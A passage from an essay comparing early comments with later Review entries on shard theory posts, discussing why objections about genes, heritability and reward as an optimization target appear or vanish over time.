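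After Pope's reply, Miller distinguished two kinds of blank slate. His deeper complaint was that shard theory started from what genes can hardwire and left out what a behaviour evolved to do. To explain jealousy, for example, evolutionary psychologists would first ask which problem it solved for our ancestors and work out the mechanism later.

In the 2022 Review, the reviewer of "Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome" based the objection on the brain's older circuits, whereas earlier objections had relied on heritability. The later objection is better because it proposes a way genes might reach learned concepts.

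### "Reward is not the optimization target": an old argument with new evidence

In "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner had anticipated and answered the main objection, that training for high reward produces a desire for reward, but the argument continued.

The post reached readers outside the forum early on. One reader congratulated Turner on its mention by the blogger Scott Alexander, which makes Turner's later regret about its limited reach seem slightly harsh. Järviniemi repeated the old objection in a mild form in his review, and gave it more weight in 2025, when there was new evidence.

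### What could explain the differences?

Hindsight clearly affected Järviniemi's review, because he named the evidence that led him to clarify it. The main reviewer of shard theory also used hindsight to judge how far the theory had spread. But the points that human values are poorly defined and that shards resemble something in neuroscience didn't require hindsight, since readers had made both when the posts were new.

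The small number of reviews is enough to explain many of the missing objections. *Shard Theory* lists 127 comments under "Reward is not the optimization target" and 67 under "The shard theory of human values" as of October 2025, while most of the posts had only one or two substantial reviews. If one in five well-informed readers would bring up heritability, two reviewers would both leave it out 64 percent of the time (0.8²), even if nobody had changed their mind.

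Some objections may also have disappeared because someone answered them. Authors often replied to early comments. Pope, for example, told Miller that he accepted a large role for genes, so a reviewer who had followed their exchange would have had less reason to repeat the complaint. But the argument about RLHF ended without agreement, so this can't be why reviewers ignored it.

Different people may have taken part in the reviews, but this is hard to check. Wentworth and Turner appear in both the early discussions and the reviews of their own work, and Järviniemi's opinion can be followed from one year to another. For most other participants, there is no early judgement to compare with a later one, so a harsher review could come from a disappointed supporter or from someone who never liked the idea.

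The Review's instructions probably affected the tone. Several reviews read like answers to Habryka's questions about what a post had added and how it had changed people's thinking. Someone reading a new post can't yet report those effects and is more likely to ask what the author will do next. But the reviewers also had at least a year of hindsight, and no one reviewed the posts under the same instructions when they were new, so the effects of the instructions and of hindsight can't be separated.
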